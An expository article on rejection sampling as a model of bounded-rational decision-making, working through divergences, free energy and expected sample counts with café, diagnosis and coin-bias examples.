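# Rejection sampling by bounded agents: how many prior samples it takes to reach a posterior

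## What the agent starts with and what it wants

Rejection sampling is a method for drawing random values from one probability distribution using samples from another. The sampler draws a candidate from the distribution it has access to, applies a random test, and either keeps the candidate or discards it and draws again. With the right test, the accepted candidates follow the target distribution exactly. Researchers on bounded rationality, the study of decision-makers with limited time and computing power, use the method as a model of deliberation in which ideas come to mind at random and the agent tests them until one passes. The number of ideas the agent has to test grows exponentially with the gap between what tends to come to mind and what the agent ought to believe or do.

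### An agent that can draw and score

The agent in this model can draw options at random from a distribution Q, the prior, and work out a score for any option it has drawn. The options may be beliefs, meaning hypotheses about what is true, or actions. The prior stands for whatever the agent has before it starts to think, such as a habit, past experience or a first hunch.

The agent cannot go through all of its options. Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), estimated that there are about 10^24 legal ways to play the next eight moves on each side from a middle-game chess position. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, compare the task to finding the longest straw in a huge, unsorted pile, where the searcher can do little better than draw straws at random and stop at one that is long enough. An agent that cannot go through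 all of its options also cannot compute a sum over them, which is the more awkward limitation because the formula for the distribution it wants contains such a sum.

That distribution is the target P, or posterior. The agent will act once, so it needs one draw from P and never has to write P down. In *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, Block and Polyanskiy (2023) state the underlying problem as selecting one of a number of independent draws from one distribution so that the selected draw follows another.

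### Beliefs and choices

Suppose a doctor sees a patient with a cough. From experience she gives a cold probability 0.6, flu 0.3 and pneumonia 0.1. She then hears a crackle in the chest, a sign that (in this invented example) occurs in 10 percent of colds, 20 percent of flu cases and 80 percent of pneumonias. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood L(x), the probability of the evidence if hypothesis x is true, and divides by the sum of all the products:

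P(x) = Q(x) L(x) / Z, where Z = Σ Q(x) L(x)

The products are 0.06, 0.06 and 0.08, and their sum Z is 0.2. Dividing each product by Z gives the target probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The sum is easy with three diseases, but with 10^24 hypotheses the doctor could not compute Z, even though she could still score any one hypothesis.

For a choice, utility takes the place of evidence. Someone goes out to lunch and by habit picks among three cafés with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, though the meals there are worth 0, 1 and 3 units of utility. In the account of Ortega, Braun and colleagues, the distribution this person should choose from is

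P(x) = Q(x) exp(αU(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ Q(x) exp(αU(x))

The inverse temperature α sets how strongly utility reshapes the prior. The name comes from statistical physics, where the same formula describes particles in a heat bath. At α = ln 2, or about 0.69, each extra unit of utility doubles an option's weight, so the three cafés get weights of 1, 2 and 8. Multiplying these by the prior probabilities gives 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, which sum to Z = 2, so the target probabilities are again 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

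The numbers match because the weights 1, 2 and 8 are proportional to the likelihoods 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, and dividing by Z cancels the constant factor. In general, the choice formula with α = 1 and the log-likelihood as utility is Bayes' rule. Conversely, exp(αU(x)) can serve as a likelihood in any choice problem, so Ortega and colleagues describe the choice distribution as a standard Bayesian posterior. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality and ε-Optimality* (Braun and Ortega, 2014) also treats inference as a special case, but gives the utility as the negative log-likelihood. This must be a slip, since under the paper's own formula it would shift probability towards the hypotheses that fit the evidence worst. When every option has the same prior probability, the choice formula reduces to the "softmax" rule common in economics and reinforcement learning.

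A sampler that works for one form of the problem therefore works for the other, but the reasons for wanting the target differ. Bayes' rule has its own justification, but it is less obvious why anyone should follow a rule that leads to the worst café on three days out of ten. The answer depends on the penalty for departing from the prior, and defining that penalty requires a measure of how much two distributions differ.

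### Measuring the gap between prior and target

The density ratio P(x)/Q(x) is how many times more probable an option is under the target than under the prior. In both examples the ratios are 0.5, 1 and 4. Each ratio equals the option's weight divided by Z, so an agent that can score options knows the ratios only up to an unknown constant. The doctor can tell that the ratio for pneumonia is eight times the ratio for a cold, but she would need Z to learn that the ratio for pneumonia is 4.

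The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average of the logarithm of the density ratio, with the average taken under the target:

KL(P||Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)] = 0.3 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 1 + 0.4 ln 4 ≈ 0.35

The divergence is in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the divergence here is half a bit.

The maximum divergence is the logarithm of the largest density ratio, in this case ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. It is also called the Rényi divergence of infinite order. In *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, Van Erven and Harremoës (2012) describe the family of Rényi divergences, which includes the KL divergence at order 1, and prove that the value never decreases as the order increases. The KL divergence cannot exceed the maximum divergence because it is an average of the log density ratios, and the maximum divergence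 is the largest of them.

How much the two divergences differ depends on how uneven the density ratio is. Suppose a perfect test rules out a cold but gives no other information. The target is then the prior restricted to flu and pneumonia, the density ratio is 1/0.4 for both, and both divergences equal ln 2.5, about 0.92 nats. For two normal distributions of the same width whose centres lie one standard deviation apart, the KL divergence is half a nat, but the maximum divergence is infinite because the density ratio grows without limit in one of the tails. In *On Channel Simulation with Causal Rejection Samplers*, Goc and Flamich (2024) prove that, for a broad class of samplers, the number of prior samples needed for exact sampling depends on the maximum divergence. The KL divergence gives only a lower bound on that number.

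Both measures run from the target to the prior, and swapping the two distributions gives different numbers. In the example, KL(Q||P) is 0.28 nats instead of 0.35, but the difference can be much larger. If a diner wants the best café for certain and habit leads there one time in ten, the KL divergence from target to prior is ln 10, about 2.30 nats. The reverse divergence is infinite, because habit often leads to cafés that the target excludes. A sampler can still reach this target by rejecting those draws, but it fails if the target requires an option that the prior never produces, in which case the divergence from target to prior is infinite. Notation varies between the original papers. Block and Polyanskiy write ν for the target and μ for the prior, while Goc and Flamich use Q for the target and P for the prior, the opposite of the notation in Ortega and colleagues.

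### Why the choice posterior is worth wanting

Ortega and colleagues judge a way of choosing by its free energy. For any distribution R over the options, this is the expected utility minus 1/α times the KL divergence from the prior:

F[R] = Σ R(x) U(x) − (1/α) KL(R||Q)

The first term rewards good options and the second charges for departing from the prior, at a price of 1/α units of utility per nat. (In physics free energy has the opposite sign, and systems minimise it.)

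Showing that the choice posterior P maximises this quantity takes a few lines. Take logarithms in the formula for P and solve for the utility:

U(x) = (1/α) ln [P(x)/Q(x)] + (1/α) ln Z

Put this into the definition of F[R]. The terms that contain Q cancel, and what remains is

F[R] = (1/α) ln Z − (1/α) KL(R||P)

Only the last term depends on R. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the free energy has a single maximum, at R = P, where it equals (1/α) ln Z.

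In the café example that maximum is 1, an expected utility of 1.5 minus an information cost of 0.5. Sticking to habit has no information cost and yields 0.6. Going to the best café every time yields 3 units of utility, but at this α the information cost is 3.32, for a net loss of 0.32. So by this standard the diner who ends up in the worst café on three days out of ten is making no mistake, because any further gain in expected utility would be smaller than the added information cost.

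The standard depends on using the KL divergence as the cost. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) derives the logarithm in the divergence from three requirements on the cost of narrowing down a set of possibilities. The cost should depend only on the probability of the narrower set given the wider one, it should be higher when that probability is lower, and it should be the same whether the narrowing happens in one step or two. Only a multiple of the negative logarithm of the probability meets all three. Whether this cost applies to an agent whose cost is counted in samples is disputed.

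At α = 0, every weight is 1 and the target is the prior, so the agent acts on habit without deliberating. As α grows, the target concentrates on the option with the highest utility.

| α | Probabilities of the three cafés | Expected utility | KL divergence (nats) | Maximum divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.69 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 1.50 | 0.35 | 1.39 |
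| 1.39 | 0.07, 0.15, 0.78 | 2.49 | 1.34 | 2.05 |
| → ∞ | 0, 0, 1 | 3.00 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

As α goes to infinity, the agent becomes the perfectly rational agent of textbook economics, who always takes the best option. If several options tie for best, the agent chooses among them in proportion to their prior probabilities. Ortega and colleagues describe this limit as the uniform distribution over the best options, which is right only if the prior gives them equal probability. If the second café were also worth 3 units, the diner would choose it three times out of four, because the prior, set by habit, gives it probability 0.3 and the third café 0.1.

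### Where the idea comes from

The oldest part is the sampling method, which John von Neumann described in *Various Techniques Used in Connection With Random Digits* (1951) while looking for ways to make random numbers on early computers. In one example, he tosses a biased coin twice, starts again if both tosses agree, and otherwise takes the first toss. The result is exactly fair whatever the bias, but the procedure is at most a quarter as efficient as tossing a fair coin. He also discarded draws to turn uniform random numbers into numbers with any bounded density on the unit interval, and observed that the efficiency depends on the ratio of the density's average to its maximum. For a uniform prior on that interval, this ratio is one divided by the largest ratio of posterior to prior density.

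Simon came to the subject from economics, and in the 1955 paper he wanted to replace the all-knowing "economic man" with a chooser whose information and computing capacity are those of real organisms. In one of his examples, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price and has to accept or reject each offer before seeing the next. Simon called such a threshold an "aspiration level", a term he took from psychology, and stopping at the first option that reaches it is now known as satisficing. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, credit the paper with the first formal model of choice by a boundedly rational agent, although the phrase "bounded rationality" first appeared in Simon's work two years later. Simon's seller applies a fixed cut-off, so there is no randomness in the acceptance test itself.

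The information-theoretic account began with Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun, who proposed in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) that a decision-maker trades utility against the KL divergence from an initial default policy. Others have since used the formula. For instance, *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making* (2021) applies it in economics, with the divergence from prior beliefs as the cost of acquiring information.

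An old objection to this kind of theory is that weighing utility against the effort of thinking is a harder problem than maximising utility alone, and that this weighing takes effort too, which must itself be weighed, and so on without end. In their 2012 paper, Ortega and Braun reply that the agent searches at random until its resources run out, without weighing anything, and that an outside observer can describe the resulting choices as a trade-off. Ortega and colleagues then gave the agent a definite procedure, in which it draws from the prior and applies von Neumann's random test. The test has two settings, α and an aspiration level in Simon's sense.

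## Running the rejection sampler

The sampler repeats one short round until a candidate passes:

1. Draw a candidate x from the prior Q.
2. Compute its acceptance chance, a(x) = P(x) / (M Q(x)). The ceiling M is a number at least as large as every density ratio, so the chance never exceeds 1.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is no larger than a(x), stop and return x. Otherwise discard x and go back to step 1.

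For actions, Ortega and colleagues write the probability of accepting a candidate x as exp(α(U(x) − U*)), where U* is the aspiration level. A candidate with utility U* is always accepted, and when α = ln 2, each unit of utility below U* halves the probability.

Step 2 can be run without computing the sum Z, because all the density ratios share the divisor Z, which cancels when M is set to the largest of them. Devroye (2006) points out in *Nonuniform Random Variate Generation* that awkward normalising constants often cancel in the test this way. The doctor divides each likelihood by the largest one, 0.8, and gets acceptance chances of 0.125 for a cold, 0.25 for flu and 1 for pneumonia. The diner sets U* = 3, the value of the best café, and gets the same three acceptance chances.

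The routine also works when the prior is a language model. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) uses it to draw text from a model's distribution reweighted by a reward. The model generates candidates, and the sampler accepts or rejects each one based on its reward.

### Why the accepted draws follow the target

In any one round, the sampler draws x with probability Q(x) and then keeps it with chance a(x). The probability that both happen is

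Q(x) × P(x) / (M Q(x)) = P(x) / M

The prior has cancelled out of this expression. The target probabilities sum to 1, so summing the expression over all options gives 1/M. This is the acceptance probability p, the chance that a round ends in an acceptance. Given an acceptance, the probability that the accepted option is x is P(x)/M divided by 1/M, which is P(x). Rejected draws don't affect later rounds, so this result holds whichever round produces the acceptance.

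In the café example, the probabilities of drawing and keeping each café are 0.6 × 0.125 = 0.075, 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. They sum to 0.25, and dividing each by 0.25 gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, which matches the target from the formula.

Devroye instead justifies the method with areas. The curve MQ lies above the target density P. Pairing a draw from the prior with a random height below MQ gives a point that is equally likely to land anywhere under MQ. The test keeps the point if it also lies under P. The kept points are spread evenly under P, so their horizontal positions follow P. The area under MQ is M and the area under P is 1, so the test keeps a fraction 1/M of the points.

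Theorem 1 of Ortega and colleagues gives the result for actions. When α is positive, the rule min{1, exp(α(U(x) − U*))} produces the choice posterior exactly if U* is at least the highest utility of any option. They note in the proof that exp(αU*)/Z is then a valid ceiling. The theorem also covers negative α, which makes bad options more likely and can represent an adversary's choices. U* must then be no higher than the lowest utility.

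The proof assumes that a rejected option can be drawn again. In the sketch that opens their paper, Ortega and colleagues instead have the agent draw without replacement, which makes almost no difference with a million options but a large difference with three. A diner who crosses off each rejected café chooses the three cafés with probabilities of about 0.10, 0.17 and 0.73. This takes 2.2 draws on average instead of 4 and leads to better lunches, but the choices no longer follow the target distribution.

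### How many draws a run takes

Each round succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, so the number of draws N follows a geometric distribution:

Pr(N = k) = (1 − p)^(k−1) p

The agent always makes one draw, and with probability 1 − p it rejects that draw and starts over. The expected number of draws is therefore E[N] = 1 + (1 − p) E[N], which gives E[N] = 1/p = M. The diner considers four cafés on average, counting repeats. The smallest ceiling M that works is the largest density ratio, whose logarithm is the maximum divergence.

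An agent with a deadline may care more about the chance of finishing in time. All of the first n draws fail with probability (1 − p)^n. For this to be at most δ, the agent needs

n = ln δ / ln(1 − p), rounded up

The diner needs 17 draws for a 99 percent chance of success. Block and Polyanskiy use the simpler figure M ln(1/δ), which is always enough and here gives 19. Raising the chance from 99 to 99.99 percent only doubles the number of draws.

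Run times vary a great deal. When M is large, about 37 percent of runs take longer than the mean, and 5 percent take more than three times the mean. Earlier rejections don't reduce the expected number of further draws, which is still M even after twenty rejections.

Freer, Roy and Tenenbaum (2012), in *Towards common-sense reasoning via conditional simulation*, give an example with a deterministic test. Their program, QUERY, draws whole numbers from 1 to 180 until one is divisible by 2, 3 and 5. Six numbers qualify, so the program needs 30 draws on average. Its running time has no upper limit, but it stops with probability one. Freer and colleagues offer QUERY as a definition of updating on evidence, not as a practical way to compute posteriors.

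The number of options does not appear in any of these formulas. Ortega and colleagues simulated an agent with a million policies, a uniform prior, and utilities equal to the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. The number of policies the agent inspected grew roughly in proportion to α. For large α the formula gives a mean of about 2α draws, so at α = 50 the agent inspects about 100 policies and obtains an average utility of 0.98. It would still inspect about 100 if there were a billion policies with the same spread of utilities.

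### Setting the ceiling

The agent has to choose M or U* before it starts, without having seen all the options. The table shows how different aspiration levels affect the diner, with α = ln 2 throughout.

| Aspiration level U* | Ceiling M | Acceptance chances | Mean draws | Resulting probabilities | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 0.03, 0.06, 0.25 | 16 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 1.50 |
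| 3 | 4 | 0.13, 0.25, 1 | 4 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25, 0.50, 1 | 2.5 | 0.38, 0.38, 0.25 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50, 1, 1 | 1.4 | 0.43, 0.43, 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60 |

If U* is too high, the output is still exactly right, but the agent takes more draws than necessary. Every acceptance probability shrinks by the same factor, so the proportions among accepted options stay the same and the mean number of draws grows by a factor of exp(α(U* − max U)). A diner who sets U* at 5 when the best meal is worth 3 makes four times as many draws as one who sets it at 3.

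If U* is too low, the run is shorter but the output is wrong. Options above U* would need an acceptance chance greater than 1, and since no chance can exceed 1, they come up less often than they should. Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, work out the resulting distribution. It is proportional to

min{P(x), M Q(x)}

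The sampler clips the target wherever it exceeds M times the prior, then rescales it so that the probabilities sum to 1. For the diner with U* = 1, the ceiling is 1 and the clipped values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Dividing by their sum, 0.7, gives the fourth row of the table.

Clipping affects the options that are much more probable under the target than under the prior, which are the ones deliberation was supposed to find. All options above the ceiling keep their relative frequencies from the prior. With U* = 0, the sampler accepts every café, so the diner chooses by habit again.

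Eikema and colleagues also bound the error, measured as the total variation distance between the clipped distribution and the target. This distance is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event. It is at most the target probability of options above the ceiling. With U* = 1, the bound is 0.4 and the actual distance is 0.26.

The error can be very small even when no ceiling bounds the density ratio. In one test, Eikema and colleagues used a Poisson prior with mean 10 and a Poisson target with mean 11. The density ratio grows by 10 percent with each extra count, without limit, so exact rejection sampling is impossible. But with a ceiling of about 4, the sampler clipped the ratio only at counts above 25, which are very rare. It accepted a quarter of its draws and came within 0.0001 of the target in total variation distance.

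Ortega and colleagues rule out any U* below the highest utility because it would break the search model on which they build their theory. Simon's house seller, however, uses such a U*. If U* stays fixed while α goes to infinity, options with utility below U* are never accepted, and all others are accepted as soon as they are drawn. The seller's accepted offers then follow the prior restricted to offers with utility of at least U*.

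It is less clear how an agent would know the right ceiling. *Regenerative Rejection Sampling* (2026) lists a known upper bound on the ratio as a requirement of the method, and warns that a loose bound makes the method highly inefficient. Sometimes the bound can be calculated. Devroye draws from a normal distribution using a double exponential prior, whose tails are heavier, and calculus gives a ceiling of √(2e/π), about 1.32. The bound can also follow from the scale of the scores. If utilities run from 0 to 1 by definition, U* = 1 is safe. Likelihoods of discrete evidence are also at most 1, because they are probabilities. A doctor who did not know that the largest likelihood was 0.8 could use 1 instead, and would need five draws on average instead of four. With more detailed evidence, the likelihoods are all tiny and a limit of 1 is far too loose.

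### Testing many candidates at once

The test compares each candidate with a fixed standard, not with other candidates, so an agent can test many at once. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work. Ortega and colleagues contrast this test with a search for the best option, which requires comparing options with each other. In Block and Polyanskiy's description, the sampler takes a batch of n draws, accepts each with probability P(x)/(M Q(x)), and returns any accepted one. If seventeen friends each think of one café and test it at the same time, they will find an acceptable one 99 percent of the time.

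If several candidates pass, the agent must choose among them without considering what they are. If the seventeen friends take the best of the accepted cafés, they will end up at the top café about 84 percent of the time, instead of the target of 40 percent.

When tests run in parallel, keeping the first acceptances to arrive can also distort the result by favouring candidates that are quick to test. Alamoudi, Reck and colleagues (2024) discuss this in *A wall-time minimizing parallelization strategy for approximate Bayesian computation*, for scientific models whose running time depends on the values being tested. The remedy is to let all running simulations finish and keep the accepted candidates that started earliest. A mind that considered several ideas in parallel and acted on the first to pass would likewise be biased towards ideas that are quick to evaluate.

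### A coin with an unknown bias

Suppose an agent wants to learn the bias θ of a coin, meaning its chance of landing heads. Under the prior, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The coin then shows 8 heads in 10 tosses. The likelihood of the exact sequence is

L(θ) = θ^8 (1 − θ)^2

and its average over the prior is Z = 8! × 2! / 11! = 1/495. The density ratio is therefore 495 θ^8 (1 − θ)^2. It is largest at θ = 0.8, where the likelihood is 0.00671 and the ratio is 3.32.

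An agent that can evaluate the likelihood divides L(θ) by 0.00671 and accepts the draw with that probability. It accepts a draw of θ = 0.35 1.4 percent of the time, θ = 0.6 40 percent of the time, and θ = 0.75 93 percent of the time. The mean number of draws is 3.32, so the overall acceptance probability is 1/3.32 = 0.301. For a 99 percent chance of at least one acceptance, the agent needs ln 0.01 / ln 0.699 = 12.9 draws, rounded up to 13.

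An agent that cannot calculate L(θ) can still run the sampler if it can imagine tossing a coin. It draws a bias, simulates ten tosses with that bias, and keeps the bias if the simulated tosses match the real ones. Each bias is then accepted with the probability that it produces the data, though the agent never computes that probability. Von Neumann had already noticed that one can often carry out the acceptance test without calculating the function it depends on.

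The number of draws needed depends on what counts as a match. If the agent accepts any simulation with 8 heads, it needs 11 draws on average, because under a uniform prior on the bias, every number of heads from 0 to 10 is equally likely. If it accepts only the exact sequence observed, it needs 495 draws on average, because 8 heads can fall in 45 orders and 45 × 11 = 495.

| Test | Mean draws, 8 heads in 10 | For a 99% chance | Mean draws, 80 heads in 100 | For a 99% chance |
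|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the likelihood | 3.3 | 13 | 10 | 44 |
| Simulate, match the number of heads | 11 | 49 | 101 | 463 |
| Simulate, match the exact sequence | 495 | 2,278 | 5.4 × 10^22 | 2.5 × 10^23 |

All three tests produce the same posterior because each keeps θ with probability proportional to θ^8 (1 − θ)^2. Only the constant differs. The two simulating agents are in effect running the ordinary sampler with ceilings of 11 and 495, although 3.32 would be enough. Matching the sequence is equivalent to using 1 as the upper limit on the likelihood, when the largest likelihood is 0.00671. Matching the number of heads takes fewer samples, but even the best candidate, θ = 0.8, gives 8 heads in only 30 percent of simulations, so the agent rejects most of its good draws.

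With ten times as many tosses, the gaps widen. For the agent that evaluates the likelihood, the relative likelihood of each bias is raised to the tenth power, so θ = 0.6 passes about once in 9,400 draws instead of 40 percent of the time. The range of biases that pass easily shrinks with the square root of the number of tosses, and the mean number of draws rises about threefold, to 10. For the agent that matches the number of heads, the mean rises in proportion to the number of possible counts, from 11 to 101. The agent that matches the sequence must reproduce one particular order out of 5.4 × 10^20, which would take more than a million years at a billion draws a second.

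The order of the tosses carries no information about the bias, so the third agent uses extra samples to match it unnecessarily. The number of heads is a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps all the information in the data about the unknown quantity. *Estimating parameters of a stochastic cell invasion model* notes that matching a sufficient statistic gives the exact posterior, but that such statistics are usually hard to find.

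The two simulation methods are the simplest forms of approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), which scientists use when they can simulate a model but cannot calculate its likelihood. Despite the name, both are exact here. They become approximate when the agent accepts near misses or uses a summary that loses information. Accepting 7, 8 or 9 heads out of 10 would cut the mean number of draws from 11 to 3.7. The average bias among accepted draws would stay at 0.75, but their standard deviation would rise from 0.120 to 0.137, so the agent would be less certain than the evidence warrants.

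Lintusaari, Gutmann and colleagues (2016), in *Fundamentals and Recent Developments in Approximate Bayesian Computation*, ran the same comparison on a model of tuberculosis spreading through a population. They estimated the transmission rate from the sizes of 11 clusters among 20 infected people, where each cluster shared one strain of the bacterium. Of 20 million simulated outbreaks, 40,000 (one in 500) matched every cluster size, and the accepted transmission rates closely followed the exact posterior. Matching only the number of clusters gave almost the same posterior, but matching an index of genetic diversity instead moved the estimates towards higher transmission rates. With only 100,000 simulations, matching every cluster size left about 200 accepted values and a visibly wrong posterior, while matching the number of clusters still worked well.

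## Calculating the expected number of samples

A rejection sampler makes M draws on average, where M is its ceiling on the density ratio. For actions the ceiling is exp(αU*)/Z, so

E[N] = exp(αU*) / Z

Anyone who knows Z can calculate the expected number of samples from this formula, but it shows little about why some problems need more samples than others. Taking logarithms helps, because ln E[N] is the sum of the KL divergence and a term that depends on how far the agent's choices fall short of its aspiration level.

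### Splitting the cost in two

Start from the formula for the choice posterior, solved for utility:

αU(x) = ln [P(x)/Q(x)] + ln Z

Now average both sides over the target. The left side becomes αE_P[U], where E_P[U] is the expected utility of an agent that chooses from P. On the right, the average log density ratio is the KL divergence by definition, and ln Z is a constant. This gives ln Z = αE_P[U] − KL(P||Q). Since ln E[N] = αU* − ln Z,

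ln E[N] = KL(P||Q) + α(U* − E_P[U])

The identity holds for any U* at or above the highest utility. An average cannot exceed the maximum, so the second term is never negative, and therefore

E[N] ≥ exp(KL(P||Q))

In *Adaptive information-theoretic bounded rational decision-making with parametric priors*, Grau-Moya and Braun (2015) state this inequality as the link between the number of samples and the information cost of a decision. They also simulated agents with ten possible actions in five environments, and found that agents with a higher inverse temperature needed more samples.

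The café example is easiest to calculate in bits, because at α = ln 2 each unit of utility equals one bit. The KL divergence is half a bit. The diner's expected utility is 1.5 and the aspiration level is 3, so the shortfall adds 1.5 bits. The total is 2 bits, which gives 2² = 4 expected draws. Without the shortfall, the expected number would be about 1.4, so the shortfall accounts for most of the draws in this example.

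For beliefs, the log-likelihood takes the place of αU, and an upper limit L* on the likelihood takes the place of the aspiration level. The second term becomes the average of ln [L*/L(x)] under the target. In both versions this is the average of −ln a(x), where a(x) is the acceptance chance:

ln E[N] = KL(P||Q) + E_P[−ln a(x)]

The bound is exact only when the second term is zero, which requires every option that the target can produce to pass the test with certainty. The target is then the prior restricted to some set of options, as with the doctor's perfect test for a cold. That test leaves flu and pneumonia, which have a combined prior probability of 0.4, so the doctor needs exp(KL) = 2.5 draws on average. To get the proportions right for any other target, the sampler must sometimes reject candidates that the target allows.

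When U* equals the highest utility, ln E[N] is the maximum divergence. The identity then implies that the two divergences differ by α times the gap between the highest utility and the average utility under the target.

Ortega and colleagues derive the same identity differently. They define the complexity of a search as (1/α) ln E[N] and picture deliberation as throwing darts at random into a large region until one lands in a smaller region inside it. The complexity of the whole search is the average complexity of reaching a particular option, plus KL/α, which they describe as a penalty for not knowing in advance which option will come up. In their model, the complexity of reaching option x is U* − U(x). Substituting this and multiplying by α gives the identity above.

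Their version also shows how the number of draws relates to free energy. Dividing the identity by α gives

(1/α) ln E[N] = U* − F

where F is the maximum free energy, (1/α) ln Z. The diner has F = 1 and U* = 3, a difference of 2 units, and at this α each unit doubles the number of draws. The information cost in the free energy is only 0.5 of those 2 units. The other 1.5 units are the utility that the diner gives up by not always going to the best café. The KL term is therefore only part of the cost of the search, even on a logarithmic scale, although papers in this field often refer to it as the cost of deliberation.

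### Evenly spread utilities

Suppose an agent has a very large number of actions, with utilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 and equal prior probabilities. The sum Z becomes an integral:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(αu) du = (exp(α) − 1)/α

With U* = 1, the mean number of draws is α/(1 − exp(−α)), which is very close to α when α is above about 5. The expected utility is then about 1 − 1/α, and the KL divergence is about ln α − 1.

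| α | Mean draws | Expected utility | KL divergence (nats) | exp(KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.99 | 3.61 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 5.91 | 368 |

The expected number of samples is linear in the inverse temperature α but exponential in the KL divergence, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of α. Multiplying α by ten adds 2.3 nats to the divergence and multiplies the expected number of samples by ten. The target distribution concentrates on roughly the top 1/α of the utility range, and about one in α prior samples falls in that range.

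The returns to searching diminish quickly. The agent's loss compared with the best action is about 1/α, so halving the loss takes twice as many draws. An average of 10 draws gives an expected utility of 0.90, 20 draws give 0.95, and 100 give 0.99.

In this example, exp(KL) is a good guide to the number of draws. The shortfall of 1/α, multiplied by α, adds one nat to the KL divergence however large α becomes, so the real number of draws settles at e, or about 2.7, times the lower bound. But the bound can be much further off. Suppose the agent is choosing a plan with ten independent parts. The utilities for each part are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the plan's utility is the sum over its parts, and the agent draws and tests whole plans. The KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of draws are then both ten times as large. At α = 10, the KL divergence is 13.0 nats, which gives a lower bound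 of about 456,000 draws. The sampler needs 10 billion, about 22,000 times as many.

### Does the cost grow exponentially with α?

Braun and Ortega write that the average number of samples increases exponentially with the rationality parameter α. In the evenly spread example, the average increases only linearly, so their claim needs a condition.

The growth rate follows from the formula for the mean number of draws. When α rises, ln Z rises at a rate equal to the expected utility under the target, so

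d ln E[N] / dα = U* − E_P[U]

The proportional increase in the mean number of draws per unit of α equals the current shortfall. With evenly spread utilities and α = 10, the shortfall is 0.1, so raising α from 10 to 11 increases the mean number of draws by 10 percent.

If U* is above the best available utility, the shortfall can never drop below the difference between them, and the draws grow at least exponentially. Braun and Ortega give the formula for large α and a finite set of actions with a single best one:

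E[N] ≈ exp(α(U* − max U)) / Q(best action)

They require U* to be strictly greater than the best utility, but their acceptance rule also allows the two to be equal. In that case the exponential factor is 1, and the expected count levels off at 1/Q(best action) as α grows. E[N] approaches this limit from below and cannot exceed it at any α, because Z is a sum of positive terms that includes Q(best action) exp(α max U). A perfectly rational agent accepts only the best action, so it samples until that action comes up.

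The café example shows both cases:

| α | Mean draws with U* = 3 | Mean draws with U* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 4.0 | 8 |
| 1.39 | 7.8 | 31 |
| 2.08 | 9.4 | 76 |
| 3.47 | 10.0 | 319 |
| 6.93 | 10.0 | 10,240 |

Habit leads to the best café one time in ten, so a diner who knows that the best meal is worth 3 needs at most ten draws on average, whatever the value of α. If the diner instead thinks a meal worth 4 might exist, the average number of draws doubles at α = 0.69 and grows about a thousandfold at α = 6.93, while the distribution of lunches at each α stays the same.

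So the exponential growth comes from not knowing how good the best option is, which is probably common. Suppose an agent knows that its utility scale runs from 0 to 1, but the utilities of the available actions are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. If it sets U* = 1, it needs on average 24 draws at α = 10 and about 2 million at α = 100. With U* = 0.9, it would need 9 and 90.

An agent that tests actions by simulating them has the same problem. In a medical example from Freer and colleagues, a patient has just had a negative test result. Waiting would succeed with probability 0.91 and an injection with probability 0.275. Their program picks one of the two at random, simulates the outcome, and returns the action if the simulated patient does well. It chooses waiting 77 percent of the time. The program can strengthen this preference by requiring k successful simulations instead of one. Here k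 corresponds to α, and the logarithm of the success probability corresponds to utility. The implied aspiration level is 0, the logarithm of a success probability of 1, which neither action reaches.

At k = 5, the program chooses to wait 99.7 percent of the time and draws 3.2 candidates on average. At k = 50 it draws 223, and at k = 100 about 25,000, although there are only two actions. At k = 100 it rejects the right action almost every time, because even a good treatment rarely succeeds a hundred times in a row. A program that could calculate the success probabilities and divide by the larger one would never need more than two candidates on average.

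Even with the right aspiration level, the expected number of samples can level off too late to help. With a million actions whose utilities are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, the count is still almost exactly α at α = 1,000. It reaches 632,000 at α = 1,000,000 and then levels off towards a million. At that point the agent might as well evaluate every action. If the actions form a continuum, no single action has positive prior probability and the count never levels off.

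### Why the number of options drops out

The acceptance probability is the average acceptance chance over the prior, so the mean number of draws can also be written as

E[N] = 1 / E_Q[exp(−α(U* − U))]

The options affect the expected number of samples only through how much prior probability lies at each distance below U*. If each option were split into a thousand identical copies that shared its prior probability, the sampler would accept draws at the same rate.

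Ortega and colleagues make a more general version of this argument, which they call granularity. They split each option x into finer options y, such as a café into the dishes on its menu. The value of the café is then

U(x) = (1/α) ln Σ Q(y|x) exp(αU(x,y))

This is the free energy of choosing a dish once inside, so it is a little higher than the average value of the dishes. With it in the formula for Z, summing over cafés gives the same total as summing over dishes. They conclude that the success probability stays the same however finely one divides the options.

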